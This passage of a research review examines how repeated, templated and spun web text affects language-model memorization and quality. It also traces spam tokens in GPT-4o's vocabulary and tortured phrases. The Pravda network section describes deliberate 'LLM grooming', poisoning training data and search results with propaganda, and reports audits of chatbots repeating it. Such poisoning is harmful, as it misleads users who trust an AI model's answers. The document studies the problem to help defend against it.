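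The membership test shows what the models learned about individual pages. Because all the biographies share the same fixed wording, the test can separate seen from unseen ones only by their slot values. For biographies that appeared once, its AUC was 0.51 in the smaller model and 0.54 in the larger one, close to guessing. With 64 copies of the same filled-in biography, it was 0.93 and 1.00. Slot values are therefore not especially hard to learn, but the same values have to recur together. Wei and colleagues did not measure the fixed wording and the slot values separately. No one has tested either part of the prediction on templated spam.

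In a template-like version of the mosaic memory experiment, the researchers replaced the same positions in every copy with different tokens and left the rest unchanged. Memorization of the original fell about as fast as when the positions varied. This suggests that templated and spun copies have similar effects if the same share of the text changes. But the experiment measured memorization of the whole sequence, so it does not show how the model treated the slots.

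If a model writes out a templated page correctly, it may have retained that page, or it may have combined the template with a likely slot value. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, tried to separate such cases. They studied sequences that the Pythia models, a family of open language models, reproduce exactly: given 32 tokens, the model generates the next 32 as they appear in the training data. They divided these into three groups:

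- **Recitation** covers sequences with at least six duplicates in the corpus, such as licences and standard text from web pages.
- **Reconstruction** covers predictable patterns that a model can continue without having memorized the particular sequence.
- **Recollection** covers everything else, mostly sequences that appeared only a few times.

Recitation accounted for most of the memorized text at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.5% in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest. Reconstruction barely grew, but Prashanth and colleagues counted only sequences that repeat the same tokens or increase numbers step by step. A template filled in with different town names would not count as reconstruction, so their figures don't show how often models reconstruct templated spam.

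They also found that rare sequences with many close variants in the corpus were no more likely to be memorized, and sometimes less likely. This seems to conflict with the mosaic memory results because the two studies measured different things. Near-copies can raise the probability of a whole sequence while giving the model several ways to continue it. A model trained on pages for fifty towns may write the right sentence with the wrong town, which fails a test of exact reproduction.

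Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, used a broader test for predictable text. They split a training sequence into a prefix *p* and a suffix *s* and computed:

P(s | p) / P(s)

The ratio divides the probability that the model continues the prefix *p* with the suffix *s* by the average probability of *s* after randomly chosen prefixes from the training data. A low ratio means the suffix is likely in many contexts and its appearance does not depend on that particular prefix. In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would call memorized failed this test.

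Spam copies could influence a model even if they fail the test. A template's stock sentence could become common because a spammer posted it on thousands of pages. The ratio would then be low, even though the model learned the sentence from spam. The test is better suited to checking whether a model retained a particular page than whether a campaign influenced it.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that near-duplicates should count as part of the training data, because the model has seen their content even if minor details differ. Under their definition, a sequence is a member if the training data contains any sequence of the same length within a chosen distance of it. This fits the evidence from altered copies, but the choice of distance matters for templates. If an unseen page only puts a new town name into a template from the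 training data, it would be a member when the chosen distance is large enough, but not when it is zero.

They also argue that reproducing a text is evidence of memorization only if the model reproduces comparable unseen text much less often. OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of Wikipedia passages in its training data and 1.84% of matched unseen passages, the false-positive rate. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Short matches are therefore weak evidence of memorization, which is a particular problem for comment spam and short slots.

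The same comparison could show what a model learns from templated spam. Researchers could compare pages from the training data with new pages that fill the same template with combinations absent from that data. If the model gives both kinds of page the same probability, it has learned the template but not the individual pages. To measure how well it learned the fixed wording, they would also need a comparable template that was not in the training data.

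## What repetition costs in model quality

Training on repeated text can make a model worse at predicting new text. The size of the effect depends on how often each text repeats, how large the model is, and what share of the training data is repeated. Most of the evidence comes from exact copies, so applying it to spun and templated spam takes some guesswork.

### Repeating a small part or the whole corpus

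Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained a series of models on 100 billion tokens each. In a typical run, 90% of the tokens came from text that appeared once and 10% from a small pool of repeated text. When the pool was 0.1% of the total and repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters predicted new text about as well as one half its size. Repeating a larger pool a few times or a tiny pool a huge number of times did little damage.

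Repetition hurt the models' ability to copy text more than their performance on ordinary text. Hernandez and colleagues measured the loss on a paragraph from a Harry Potter novel that appeared 11 times in a row. A model can normally predict the later copies easily from the earlier ones. When only 3% of training tokens came from the repeated pool, at the most harmful number of repeats, several models did as badly on this test as models a third of their size. On ordinary text they still matched models at least 87% of their size. The repetition also weakened induction heads, the parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of a token and help copy what came after it. Further training on Python code reduced the overall damage but did not remove it.

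A year later, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, reported a much more reassuring result. They repeated the whole dataset instead of a small part. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that trained once on 178 billion. From about 400 training runs, they fitted a formula for the amount of new text that repeated text is worth. For *U* unique tokens and *r* extra passes:

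D′ = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−r/15))]

Training for four passes over the same text is worth as much as training once on 3.7 times as much unique text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times as much unique text, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much.

### The worst number of repeats

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, returned to the case where only a small part of the data repeats. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on deduplicated educational web pages, drawing 10% of the tokens from a repeated pool. They fixed the total number of tokens, so more repeats meant a smaller pool. For example, at 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model trained on 6.9 billion tokens, and its pool could be 69 million tokens repeated 10 times or 690,000 tokens repeated 1,000 times.

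At every model size, the loss on held-out pages was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. It peaked at roughly 1,400 repeats for the smallest model and roughly 155 for the largest, although the peaks are broad. At the peak, the loss was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repetition.

These increases look small, but lowering a model's loss by a few percent takes a lot of compute. Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore calculated the compute-equivalent loss, the share of training compute that repetition wasted:

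1 − C* / C

Here *C* is the compute a run used, and *C\** is the compute that a run without repetition would need to reach the same loss. They estimated *C\** from a curve fitted to their runs without repetition:

L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

On this curve, the largest model reaches a loss of about 2.93 with its full compute and 3.01 with two thirds of it, so a loss increase of less than 3% is equivalent to losing a third of the compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, repetition in the worst case wasted 19% of compute for the smallest model and 33% for the largest.

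If the repeated tokens had only been useless, they would have wasted about 10% of the training tokens, so at the peak they must have made the model worse at predicting other text. The exact percentages are less certain because the curve is based on only six training runs, one per setting.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest an explanation based on what training rewards. By their rough figures, a model with 800 million parameters has a loss of 2.0 on new text, and one with 400 million has 2.2. A model that has fully memorized a passage has a loss of 0 on it. If the larger model memorizes the repeated 10% and gets as bad as the smaller one at everything else, its average training loss is:

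0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training favours the change even though the model gets worse at new text. The damage is greatest at an intermediate number of repeats, where the model can memorize the pool but has to use much of its capacity to do so. With few repeats the pool is too large to memorize, and with very many it is so small that memorizing it takes little capacity. In their experiments, the damage did peak where the loss on the repeated text approached zero.

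Chudnovsky and colleagues found a similar peak in a linear regression, without a neural network. Their regression uses only some of the features that determine the quantity it predicts, and the missing features act like noise. This noise tends to average out over independent examples, but it adds up over copies of one example because they all have the same noise. When the pool has many more examples than the model has features, and copies make up 10% of the data, their formula implies that the error from this noise grows by a factor of about 0.9 + 0.1*c*, where *c* is the number of copies. Ten copies would nearly double this error. Once the pool has fewer examples than the model has features, the model can fit the pool using only part of its capacity, and the damage shrinks.

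As models grew, the most harmful number of repeats fell almost in proportion. If that trend continued, the number would be about eight for a model with 7 billion parameters. Most of the spun campaigns that Zhang, Wang and Voelker found on wikis had nine pages or fewer, so many small campaigns could then do more harm than a few enormous ones with the same total number of words. But this extrapolates to a model 20 times larger than any in the experiment. The trend also cannot continue indefinitely, because at about 60 billion parameters the most harmful number would be a single copy, which is no repetition.

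### What a repeated token is worth

The older results fit together better if the number of repeats is considered alongside the amount of unique text per parameter. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models on repeated data and compared them both with a single pass over the same text and with an equal amount of new text. They define the value of a repeated token as:

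η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

*D* is the total number of training tokens, *U* is the number of unique ones, and *U_eq* is the number of new tokens that would give the same loss. Suppose a model trains four times on 1 billion tokens (*U* = 1 billion, *D* = 4 billion) and reaches the same loss as it would on 3.4 billion new ones (*U_eq* = 3.4 billion). The 3 billion repeated tokens were then worth 2.4 billion new ones, or 0.8 each.

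In the main experiments, a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter.

Compared with the same amount of new text, the cost of repeating a whole corpus was about:

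ΔL = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = rN / U

*N* is the number of parameters and *r* is again the number of extra passes. The added loss is measured in bits per byte, which does not depend on how software splits text into tokens. For four passes and a total of 20 tokens per parameter, *z* is 3/5 = 0.6 and the added loss is about 0.01, which agrees with the finding that four passes do little harm. For the repeated pool in the 800-million-parameter example from 2022, *z* is 99 × 800 million / 100 million = 792, more than a thousand times higher.

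The cost does not rise a thousandfold, because only a tenth of the tokens came from that pool. When part of the data repeated, Chai and Xiong found that the cost grew with the repeated share *f* and the pool's own *z* roughly as:

f^1.63 × z^0.53

At a fixed number of repeats, a smaller share also means a smaller pool and a higher *z*, so the harm is roughly proportional to *f*^1.1. Copies that make up 1% of the tokens would therefore do about a thirteenth as much harm as copies that make up 10%. In the worst case for the 344-million-parameter model, that would reduce the wasted compute from 33% to about 3%. This estimate is rough because the formula comes from pools repeated at most 32 times, but it suggests that a modest amount of spam could waste a larger share of compute than its share of the corpus.

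In separate runs on seven sources, repetition also did more harm when the text was predictable. After 16 passes, the loss on computer code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen. Templated spam is highly predictable, so it may behave more like code. But predictability may not be the only factor. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that repeated mathematical text was nearly as good as new mathematical text, whereas heavily repeated Wikipedia text was clearly worse than new Wikipedia text.

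One of Chai and Xiong's experiments is closer to spinning. They split the words into tokens differently on each pass, so the model received the same text in slightly different forms. This raised the loss by 0.010 bits per byte after four passes but lowered it by 0.154 after 16. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went further by masking tokens or replacing them at random, which reduced the harm from training on the same data for hundreds of passes.

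A spun copy may therefore do less harm than an exact one when there are very many copies. But these experiments compared altered repeats with exact repeats, and a developer who removed the spam could replace it with new text.

### Copies with the same meaning

A reworded copy may count as a repeat for some models but not for others. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues tested this with gradients in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026). A page's gradient is a list of numbers giving the direction in which training on that page would change the model's parameters. If two pages have similar gradients, training on either one changes the model in much the same way.

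One experiment compared a model's gradients on 1,000 educational web pages with its gradients on altered versions of those pages. Some versions had 5% of their characters replaced or about 5% of their words deleted, and others had every other character capitalized. The rest were translations into Chinese, French and German. In weaker models, the gradients of a page and its altered version were often no more alike than those of two unrelated pages. In more capable models they were consistently more alike, and the similarity also increased during training.

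None of the alterations replaced words with synonyms, so the experiment did not test spinning directly. The comparison with unrelated pages is also a fairly easy test, because a page and its translation have the same subject, and two independent articles on one subject might have similar gradients too. A comparison with such articles would show how much of the similarity comes from copying.

Kazdan and colleagues also looked for texts with similar meanings in a large corpus. They embedded about 190 million pages from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, drew random samples of 10,000 to 100 million, and measured how similar pages in each sample were to their nearest neighbours. Similarity should rise with sample size, because each page has more potential neighbours. It rose at a predictable rate in samples of up to about a million pages, but much faster in samples of over 10 million. In a corpus written entirely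 by a language model, the faster rise began in samples about a tenth as large.

Small groups of copies that survived deduplication could produce this pattern. If a page has one close copy among 190 million pages, a random sample of a million pages that includes the page has a 0.5% chance of also including the copy, while a sample of 100 million has a 53% chance. Some of the close neighbours could be spun or templated pages, but others could be independent articles on the same subject.

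To estimate how much such copies reduce the useful size of a dataset, Kazdan and colleagues derived an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1) / K)

Here *n* is the number of pages and *K* is the number of distinct meanings, each equally common. The alignment ρ ranges from 0 to 1 and is roughly the similarity between the gradients of two versions of the same text, after subtracting the average gradient of all pages. Each page has about (n − 1)/K other versions in the data, and each version makes the page redundant to the degree ρ.

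Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 pages that are versions of 100 articles:

| Alignment ρ | Effective number of pages |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 167 |
| 1 | 91 |

The last figure is slightly below 100 because the formula assumes random draws, which give some articles more versions than others. At an alignment of 0.5, adding more versions of the same 100 articles could never raise the effective number above about 200. If ρ increases as models improve, the same spam becomes more redundant for a better model.

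Under this formula, extra copies are useless at worst, so it cannot describe cases where repetition makes a model worse. Such cases are fairly common at high repeat counts. In Chai and Xiong's main experiments, about a quarter of the repeated runs that could be compared ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

Kazdan and colleagues also trained models on pools of 100,000 to 100 million pages. Limited pools did little harm to the smaller models but increasingly hurt the larger ones. These runs used exact repeats as a stand-in for copies with the same meaning, because the researchers could not afford to train models large enough to recognize such copies. The larger models also trained on more tokens. The largest processed about ten times as many as the smallest, so it repeated each pool about ten times as often. The greater harm to larger models is therefore weak evidence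 that they treat reworded text as duplicates, and the gradient experiment is better evidence.

### Shared tokens or shared meaning

The gradient study and the mosaic memory experiments measured different effects, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. The mosaic memory experiments found that memorization depends mainly on the tokens that copies share, but they relied on membership tests, which use the probabilities of one particular sequence of tokens. A gradient reflects everything that training on a page would change, including what the model learns about the subject, the facts and the language. A model might learn the same fact from an English page and its French translation without getting much better at reciting either one.

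Kazdan and colleagues found that surface features dominated in weaker models, which agrees with the mosaic memory results, since those experiments used small models. Deleting one word in 20 leaves most of the wording intact, so similar gradients in that case do not show that the model responded to meaning. The translations are the clearer test, although even they can share names and numbers with the original.

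The Hubble experiments fit both accounts, because models learned facts from paraphrased biographies but gained nothing from paraphrased test questions. To settle how the two effects relate, researchers would need to measure gradient similarity and memorization on the same pairs of texts in models of several sizes.

Synonym-spun spam usually shares both wording and meaning with its source, so it is likely to increase memorization and be largely redundant. An article that a language model has thoroughly rewritten shares less wording, so it should add less to memorization of the original, but it could still be redundant for a capable model.

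### Why developers rephrase text on purpose

Some developers deliberately create several versions of the same page, as spammers do, and train on them. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite web pages in different formats. They then trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, normally half rewritten and half original, and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks.

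| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original pages only | 11.82 |
| Original pages and versions in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| DCLM, another filtered web corpus | 13.77 |
| Original pages and tutorials | 14.30 |
| Original pages and lists of questions and answers | 14.45 |
| Original pages and tables | 14.83 |
| Original pages and mathematics problems | 15.31 |

Paraphrasing pages in the style of Wikipedia improved on the source pages but did not match the best web corpus. Converting pages into tutorials, tables or problems did better than both the paraphrases and that corpus. Part of this gain may come from practice with the question formats that benchmarks use. Tables, for example, greatly improved reading comprehension but lowered the score on a test of common sense.

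Even poor sources could be useful once rewritten. Training only on pages that a classifier had rated low in educational value gave a score of 8.83. Training on a mix of good original pages and tutorials rewritten from such low-rated pages gave 12.99, higher than training on the good pages alone. A low educational rating does not mean that a page is spam, but the result suggests that some text can be worth rewriting even if it is not worth training on directly.

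Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, used a language model to rewrite each of 164,000 web pages up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. A model with 300 million parameters reached a loss of 3.55 on new web text when it trained on the originals alone, and 3.41 when it also trained on 32 versions of each. Without the rewrites, it would have needed about 1.48 times as much original text to reach the same loss. Joining all the versions of a page into one long document raised this figure to 1.64.

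This result doesn't prove that a spun campaign with 33 pages is good for a model. Kim and colleagues were studying what to do when new text runs out, so the alternative was more passes over the same 164,000 pages. They also tuned the proportion of rewritten text and the number of passes for each run, and note that without tuning the mix they would not expect adding versions always to help. The gain levelled off at about 32 versions, whereas a spammer might post hundreds of versions of one article, and nobody tunes the share of the crawl that those versions take up.

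The program that does the rewriting also matters. Kim and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters, which could add knowledge that both the page and the smaller model trained on it lacked. They give reasons to think this does not explain the whole gain. A synonym dictionary can add very little knowledge and often makes the text less accurate.

Rewritten pages can be less useful as training data when they are repetitive. Niklaus and colleagues compared two language models that rewrote pages as mathematics problems. Qwen 3 followed the instructions every time, but 115 of its 1,000 outputs had the same introduction, a problem the researchers call "template collapse". SmolLM2 gave complete solutions only 68% of the time, but no opening appeared more than three times, and models trained on its output did better than those trained on Qwen 3's. SmolLM2's own training had also included rewriting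 tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety. Across a larger set of outputs, more rigid formatting correlated weakly with lower scores (−0.29).

Rephrasing does not always help, even when developers do it carefully. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), a study of medical language models, found that one standard rephrasing method did worse than the original pages. Better methods beat the originals when there were 100,000 source pages, but their advantage shrank with a million. Mixing in original text seems to help fairly consistently. In *OptiSelect* (2026), a model with 124 million parameters did better under standard training when half of the documents were rephrased than when none or all were. All four formats in the table above also did better when mixed with original pages than alone.

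A developer who rephrases training data can choose informative sources, ask for a new explanation or a worked problem, and limit how many versions of each page the model trains on, whereas a spinner changes only enough words to get past a duplicate check. Articles that spammers rewrite with a language model fall in between. If the rewriting is accurate, a few versions may do a model little harm and could even help when new text is scarce, but many versions of a thin or false article would still take up compute that could go to training on better text.

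## Traces of mass-produced text in released models

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for spam. They can still examine a model's vocabulary, give the model the start of a known text to complete, or ask it about claims that few websites make. Researchers have found traces of mass-produced text with all three methods, although training on spam is rarely the only possible explanation. Most examples involve copied or repeated text, not spun text.

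### Spam phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary. Developers often build it by byte-pair encoding:

1. The program starts with single bytes, the basic units of stored text, as its tokens.
2. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a sample of text.
3. It joins the most frequent pair into a new token and adds that to the vocabulary.
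4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary reaches the planned size.

A long phrase becomes a single token only if it is very common in the sample. English tokens rarely extend beyond one word because the program normally splits the text at spaces first. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a whole advertising phrase can become one token.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 with a new vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. A day later Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton, listed its 100 longest Chinese tokens. According to MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o’s Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024), only three were common in everyday conversation, and the rest came from gambling or pornography. The longest Chinese tokens in the previous vocabulary, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used, were ordinary terms such as "life cycles".

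The likely source is spammers who insert advertisements into other people's websites so that search engines index the advertisements. One pornographic site's name appeared in at least five GPT-4o tokens and on a search results page of the US National Institutes of Health. As with comment spam, a filter that judges whole pages may keep the advertisement because the rest of the page is good.

In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six experts label GPT-4o's Chinese tokens of more than two characters. They counted 773 as polluted, including 459 about gambling and 219 about adult content. To label tokens in other vocabularies, they used a language model together with Google results.

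| Vocabulary | Polluted tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and later OpenAI models | 773 | 46.6% |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.68% |
| Qwen 2 to Qwen 3 | 48 | 1.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 17 | 0.17% |
| Llama 3 | 6 | 5.77% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 0% |

The 46.6% figure is uncertain. It implies about 1,660 long Chinese tokens, but the conference version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues counts more than 3,500, which would lower the share to about 22%. The definition of pollution is also broad enough to include "watch online" and "free video". Even so, GPT-4o's vocabulary clearly has far more spam than the others. Llama 3's share looks high only because its vocabulary has so few long Chinese tokens, about 100.

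### Estimating the amount of spam from token numbers

Byte-pair encoding adds the most frequent combinations first, so a token with a low ID number is usually more common than one with a high number. Zhang and colleagues built vocabularies from open corpora and fitted a curve to the results:

F(i) = a × i^b

*F* is the frequency of the token with ID *i*, and *b* is negative. In a test on mC4, a multilingual web corpus where the result could be checked, the method estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted. The true figure was 2.14%.

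For GPT-4o, they used the name of a Japanese pornographic actress, which is token 185,946. From the curve, they estimated that the name makes up 0.000085% of the Chinese text. They divided this by the name's share of the text on the Common Crawl pages that contain it, and estimated that such pages make up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data.

By this arithmetic, the name is about 0.017% of the text on those pages. If the name were twice as dense in OpenAI's sample, the estimate would halve. Density can vary a lot. For example, one news page in mC4 contained the same gambling token 67 times, mostly at the top and bottom. Zhang and colleagues also mixed pages about the actress into an open corpus at a rate of 0.5% and built a new vocabulary, in which her name became token 181,497. The result supports the curve, but it does not test the assumption about density, because the pages again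 came from Common Crawl.

The paper also reports that the actress's name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese form of "hello". This seems to be a mistake. The two tokens have almost the same ID, so the curve gives them almost the same frequency. The formula for a token's share of the text multiplies this frequency by the token's length, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two, which alone gives a ratio of 2.5.

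### What models do with spam tokens

Zhang and colleagues asked models to explain or repeat individual Chinese tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Explain, ordinary | Explain, polluted | Repeat, ordinary | Repeat, polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 81.8 | 47.9 | 97.1 | 60.3 |
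| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |

GPT-4 Turbo did better because its older vocabulary splits the same phrases into shorter, familiar tokens. The newer models receive each phrase as a single token and cannot infer its meaning from the characters. If that token was rare in their training data, they learned little about its meaning.

These failures may therefore be a sign that OpenAI removed much of the spam before training the model. Sander Land, an engineer at the AI company Cohere, told MIT Technology Review that developers sometimes train the tokenizer and the model on different data. They usually build the tokenizer early, when they may have filtered the data less. *Problematic Tokens* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also traces GPT-4o's weaknesses in Chinese and Korean to its tokenizer.

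Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that the spam was in the pretraining data but not in the later stages of training. Their evidence is that a model given one spam token often responds with others, as if it had learned that they occur together. But a model can also confuse tokens it has barely trained on, because it has not learned to tell them apart.

The blog post *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* offers more direct evidence that some spam phrases reached the models. It reports a test in which several models translated about 50 Chinese tokens, with four attempts each. GPT-5 translated about a third of them correctly in all four attempts, so it had presumably trained on text that contained those tokens. The models did better on phrases with more search results on GitHub. Some GitHub pages are spam, but others list terms for moderators to block, so a model could learn a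 spam phrase from a blocklist rather than from spam itself.

A later model's vocabulary is weak evidence of what that model was trained on. OpenAI built the tokenizer for gpt-oss, an open-weight model, by extending GPT-4o's, which kept the old spam tokens. To measure how much spam was in the data, researchers would need both the text used to train the tokenizer and the filtered pretraining corpus. They would also have to count how many separate pages contained each phrase, because a token's frequency alone doesn't show whether a phrase appeared once on each of a thousand pages or a thousand times on one page.

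### "Vegetative electron microscopy" and tortured phrases

A meaningless phrase is easier to trace than an advertisement because people have little reason to write it independently. One example is "vegetative electron microscopy", which is not a real technique. In early 2025 it appeared in nearly two dozen scientific articles, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. The publisher Elsevier defended the wording in one of them.

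Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to AI training data and called it a "digital fossil". It appears to come from two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*. Gizmodo's *A scanning error created a fake science term* explains that digitization software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. According to a summary in the AI Incident Database, GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 could reproduce the phrase in tests.

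The articles may not have gotten the phrase from a model, even though a model can produce it. The AI Incident Database also mentions a translation error from Farsi in papers from 2017 and 2019, before GPT-3 existed. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" look almost identical, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique. A chemist had flagged the phrase online by November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and a search then found several more papers, mostly with authors from Iran. Translation and copying between papers could explain these early cases. Retraction Watch's *Seven years after ‘noncompliance’ finding, whistleblowers push for retractions* (2025) also raises the possibility that a model took the phrase from the old scan and fraudsters then plagiarized the machine-generated text.

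The phrase is also very short, and a prompt about microscopy already makes "electron microscopy" likely. Researchers could control for this by testing how readily the same models produce equally meaningless phrases that nobody has published, such as "dormant electron microscopy". The test is less informative for newer models, which may have learned the phrase from news coverage of the mistake. Researchers with access to a model's training data could find every document in it that contains the phrase and check whether the phrase came from the scans, the translated papers or somewhere else.

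Spinning tools leave similar traces in scientific papers, known as tortured phrases. *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (Martel, Lentschat and Labbé, 2024) gives the example of "flag to clamor" for "signal to noise". According to *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025), a detector had flagged more than 18,000 articles containing at least five different tortured phrases, and journals had retracted only 2,900 of them.

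These phrases have a different origin from "vegetative electron microscopy", since a spinner would be unlikely to replace "scanning" with "vegetative", which is not a synonym. Software may not have spun every article the detector counted. The original *Tortured phrases* study calls the process "quite mysterious" and lists translation and text generation as other possible causes.

Even so, the 18,000 articles are a large source of probably spun text, and a quality filter is likely to keep documents of this kind. A spinner that uses a fixed dictionary will also make the same odd substitution in many unrelated papers, so a model could learn "flag to clamor" even if the articles share little else. None of these studies tested whether models reproduce such phrases. One test would be to compare the probabilities a model assigns to known tortured phrases with those it assigns to new ones made from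 equally poor synonyms.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it had about 150 sites and published 3.6 million articles a year. It collected this material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing its own. Researchers call the suspected aim "LLM grooming", which means publishing so much text that language models pick up the claims, even if few people visit the sites.

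NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in an audit published in March 2025. The Decoder reports that the questions were about 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33.55% of answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no answer in 18.22%, according to Gizmodo's *Russia is grooming global AI models to cite propaganda sources*.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. They gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, repeating each prompt four times in Britain and four in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the links to support the claim.

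The researchers blame data voids, which are topics that reliable sources have published little about. Of the 34 answers, 20 came from prompts about obscure details in Pravda stories and 14 from prompts adapted from NewsGuard's. None came from the three prompts about well-known falsehoods that major news outlets had debunked. The researchers also criticize NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing the full set, and counting answers that mentioned a claim while flagging it as disinformation.

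Their low rate is not very precise, because the 416 answers came from only 13 prompts. A data void does not rule out grooming, because a network that publishes millions of articles may fill such gaps deliberately. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially. Lawfare argues that some chatbot errors come from accidental exposure to widely repeated falsehoods and others from deliberate attempts to influence the systems.

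In an October 2026 test of data voids, GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only about claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but had little or no mainstream coverage. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral in 71%. Of the answers that repeated it, Claude presented the claim as true in 28% (about 20% of all its answers) and Mistral in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

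These rates are hard to compare because the audits used different questions and counted different things. If an answer attributes a claim to the Russian defence ministry and adds that nobody has confirmed it, GDI counts the answer as a repetition, but Alyukov and colleagues would not count it as support for the claim. The high rates also come from questions that ordinary users seldom ask.

### Training or live search

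All three audits tested systems that could search the web. A chatbot with live search retrieves pages when a user asks a question, adds their text to the prompt and bases its answer on them, so it can repeat a claim that was never in its training data. The operator can immediately block an unreliable site from the search results, but removing what a model learned in training may require retraining it.

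Some of the answers almost certainly came from search. When GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude cited Russian reports from only weeks earlier, in July 2026. In NewsGuard's audit, seven of the ten chatbots cited specific Pravda articles.

GDI also tested Claude with 191 sites blocked from its searches. Those sites appeared in the results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the block and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. Other sites may have carried the same claims, or Claude may have learned some of them in training. With only 34 pairs, the test could also have missed a real effect.

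DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked at training data directly. Common Crawl had captured 37 articles from the English Pravda site by November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, equal to only 0.002% of the roughly 2 billion pages in a single crawl. DFRLab nevertheless expects the articles to skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. Their share could be much higher on an obscure subject, but DFRLab did not measure this, and developers filter Common Crawl pages before training on them.

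DFRLab then tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model without live search, by giving it the opening sentences of known articles. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles appeared, so the test could not show whether it had memorized them. The results for other material were mixed:

- **RT.** The model completed a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.
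- **Doppelgänger.** The model did not reproduce text from a site run by this Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.
- **Glassbridge.** Common Crawl had saved only empty pages from this pro-China network, because its crawler does not run the scripts that load the articles. The model did reproduce a press release that the network had published as ordinary text.

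The RT result is strong evidence that the model trained on that article, since nobody could guess so much of the wording. It does not show that the 17 archived copies were the reason, because deduplication may have reduced them to one, and other websites may have reprinted the text. It also does not show that the model would endorse the article's claims when asked about them. The Doppelgänger result is weaker evidence that the site was absent from the training data, because models in controlled experiments often failed to recite passages they had trained on several times.

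The Pravda network republishes other people's material, so a model that repeats one of its claims without searching may have learned it from RT or a social media post. Finding Pravda pages in the training data would not show which source the model learned the claim from if the original was there too.

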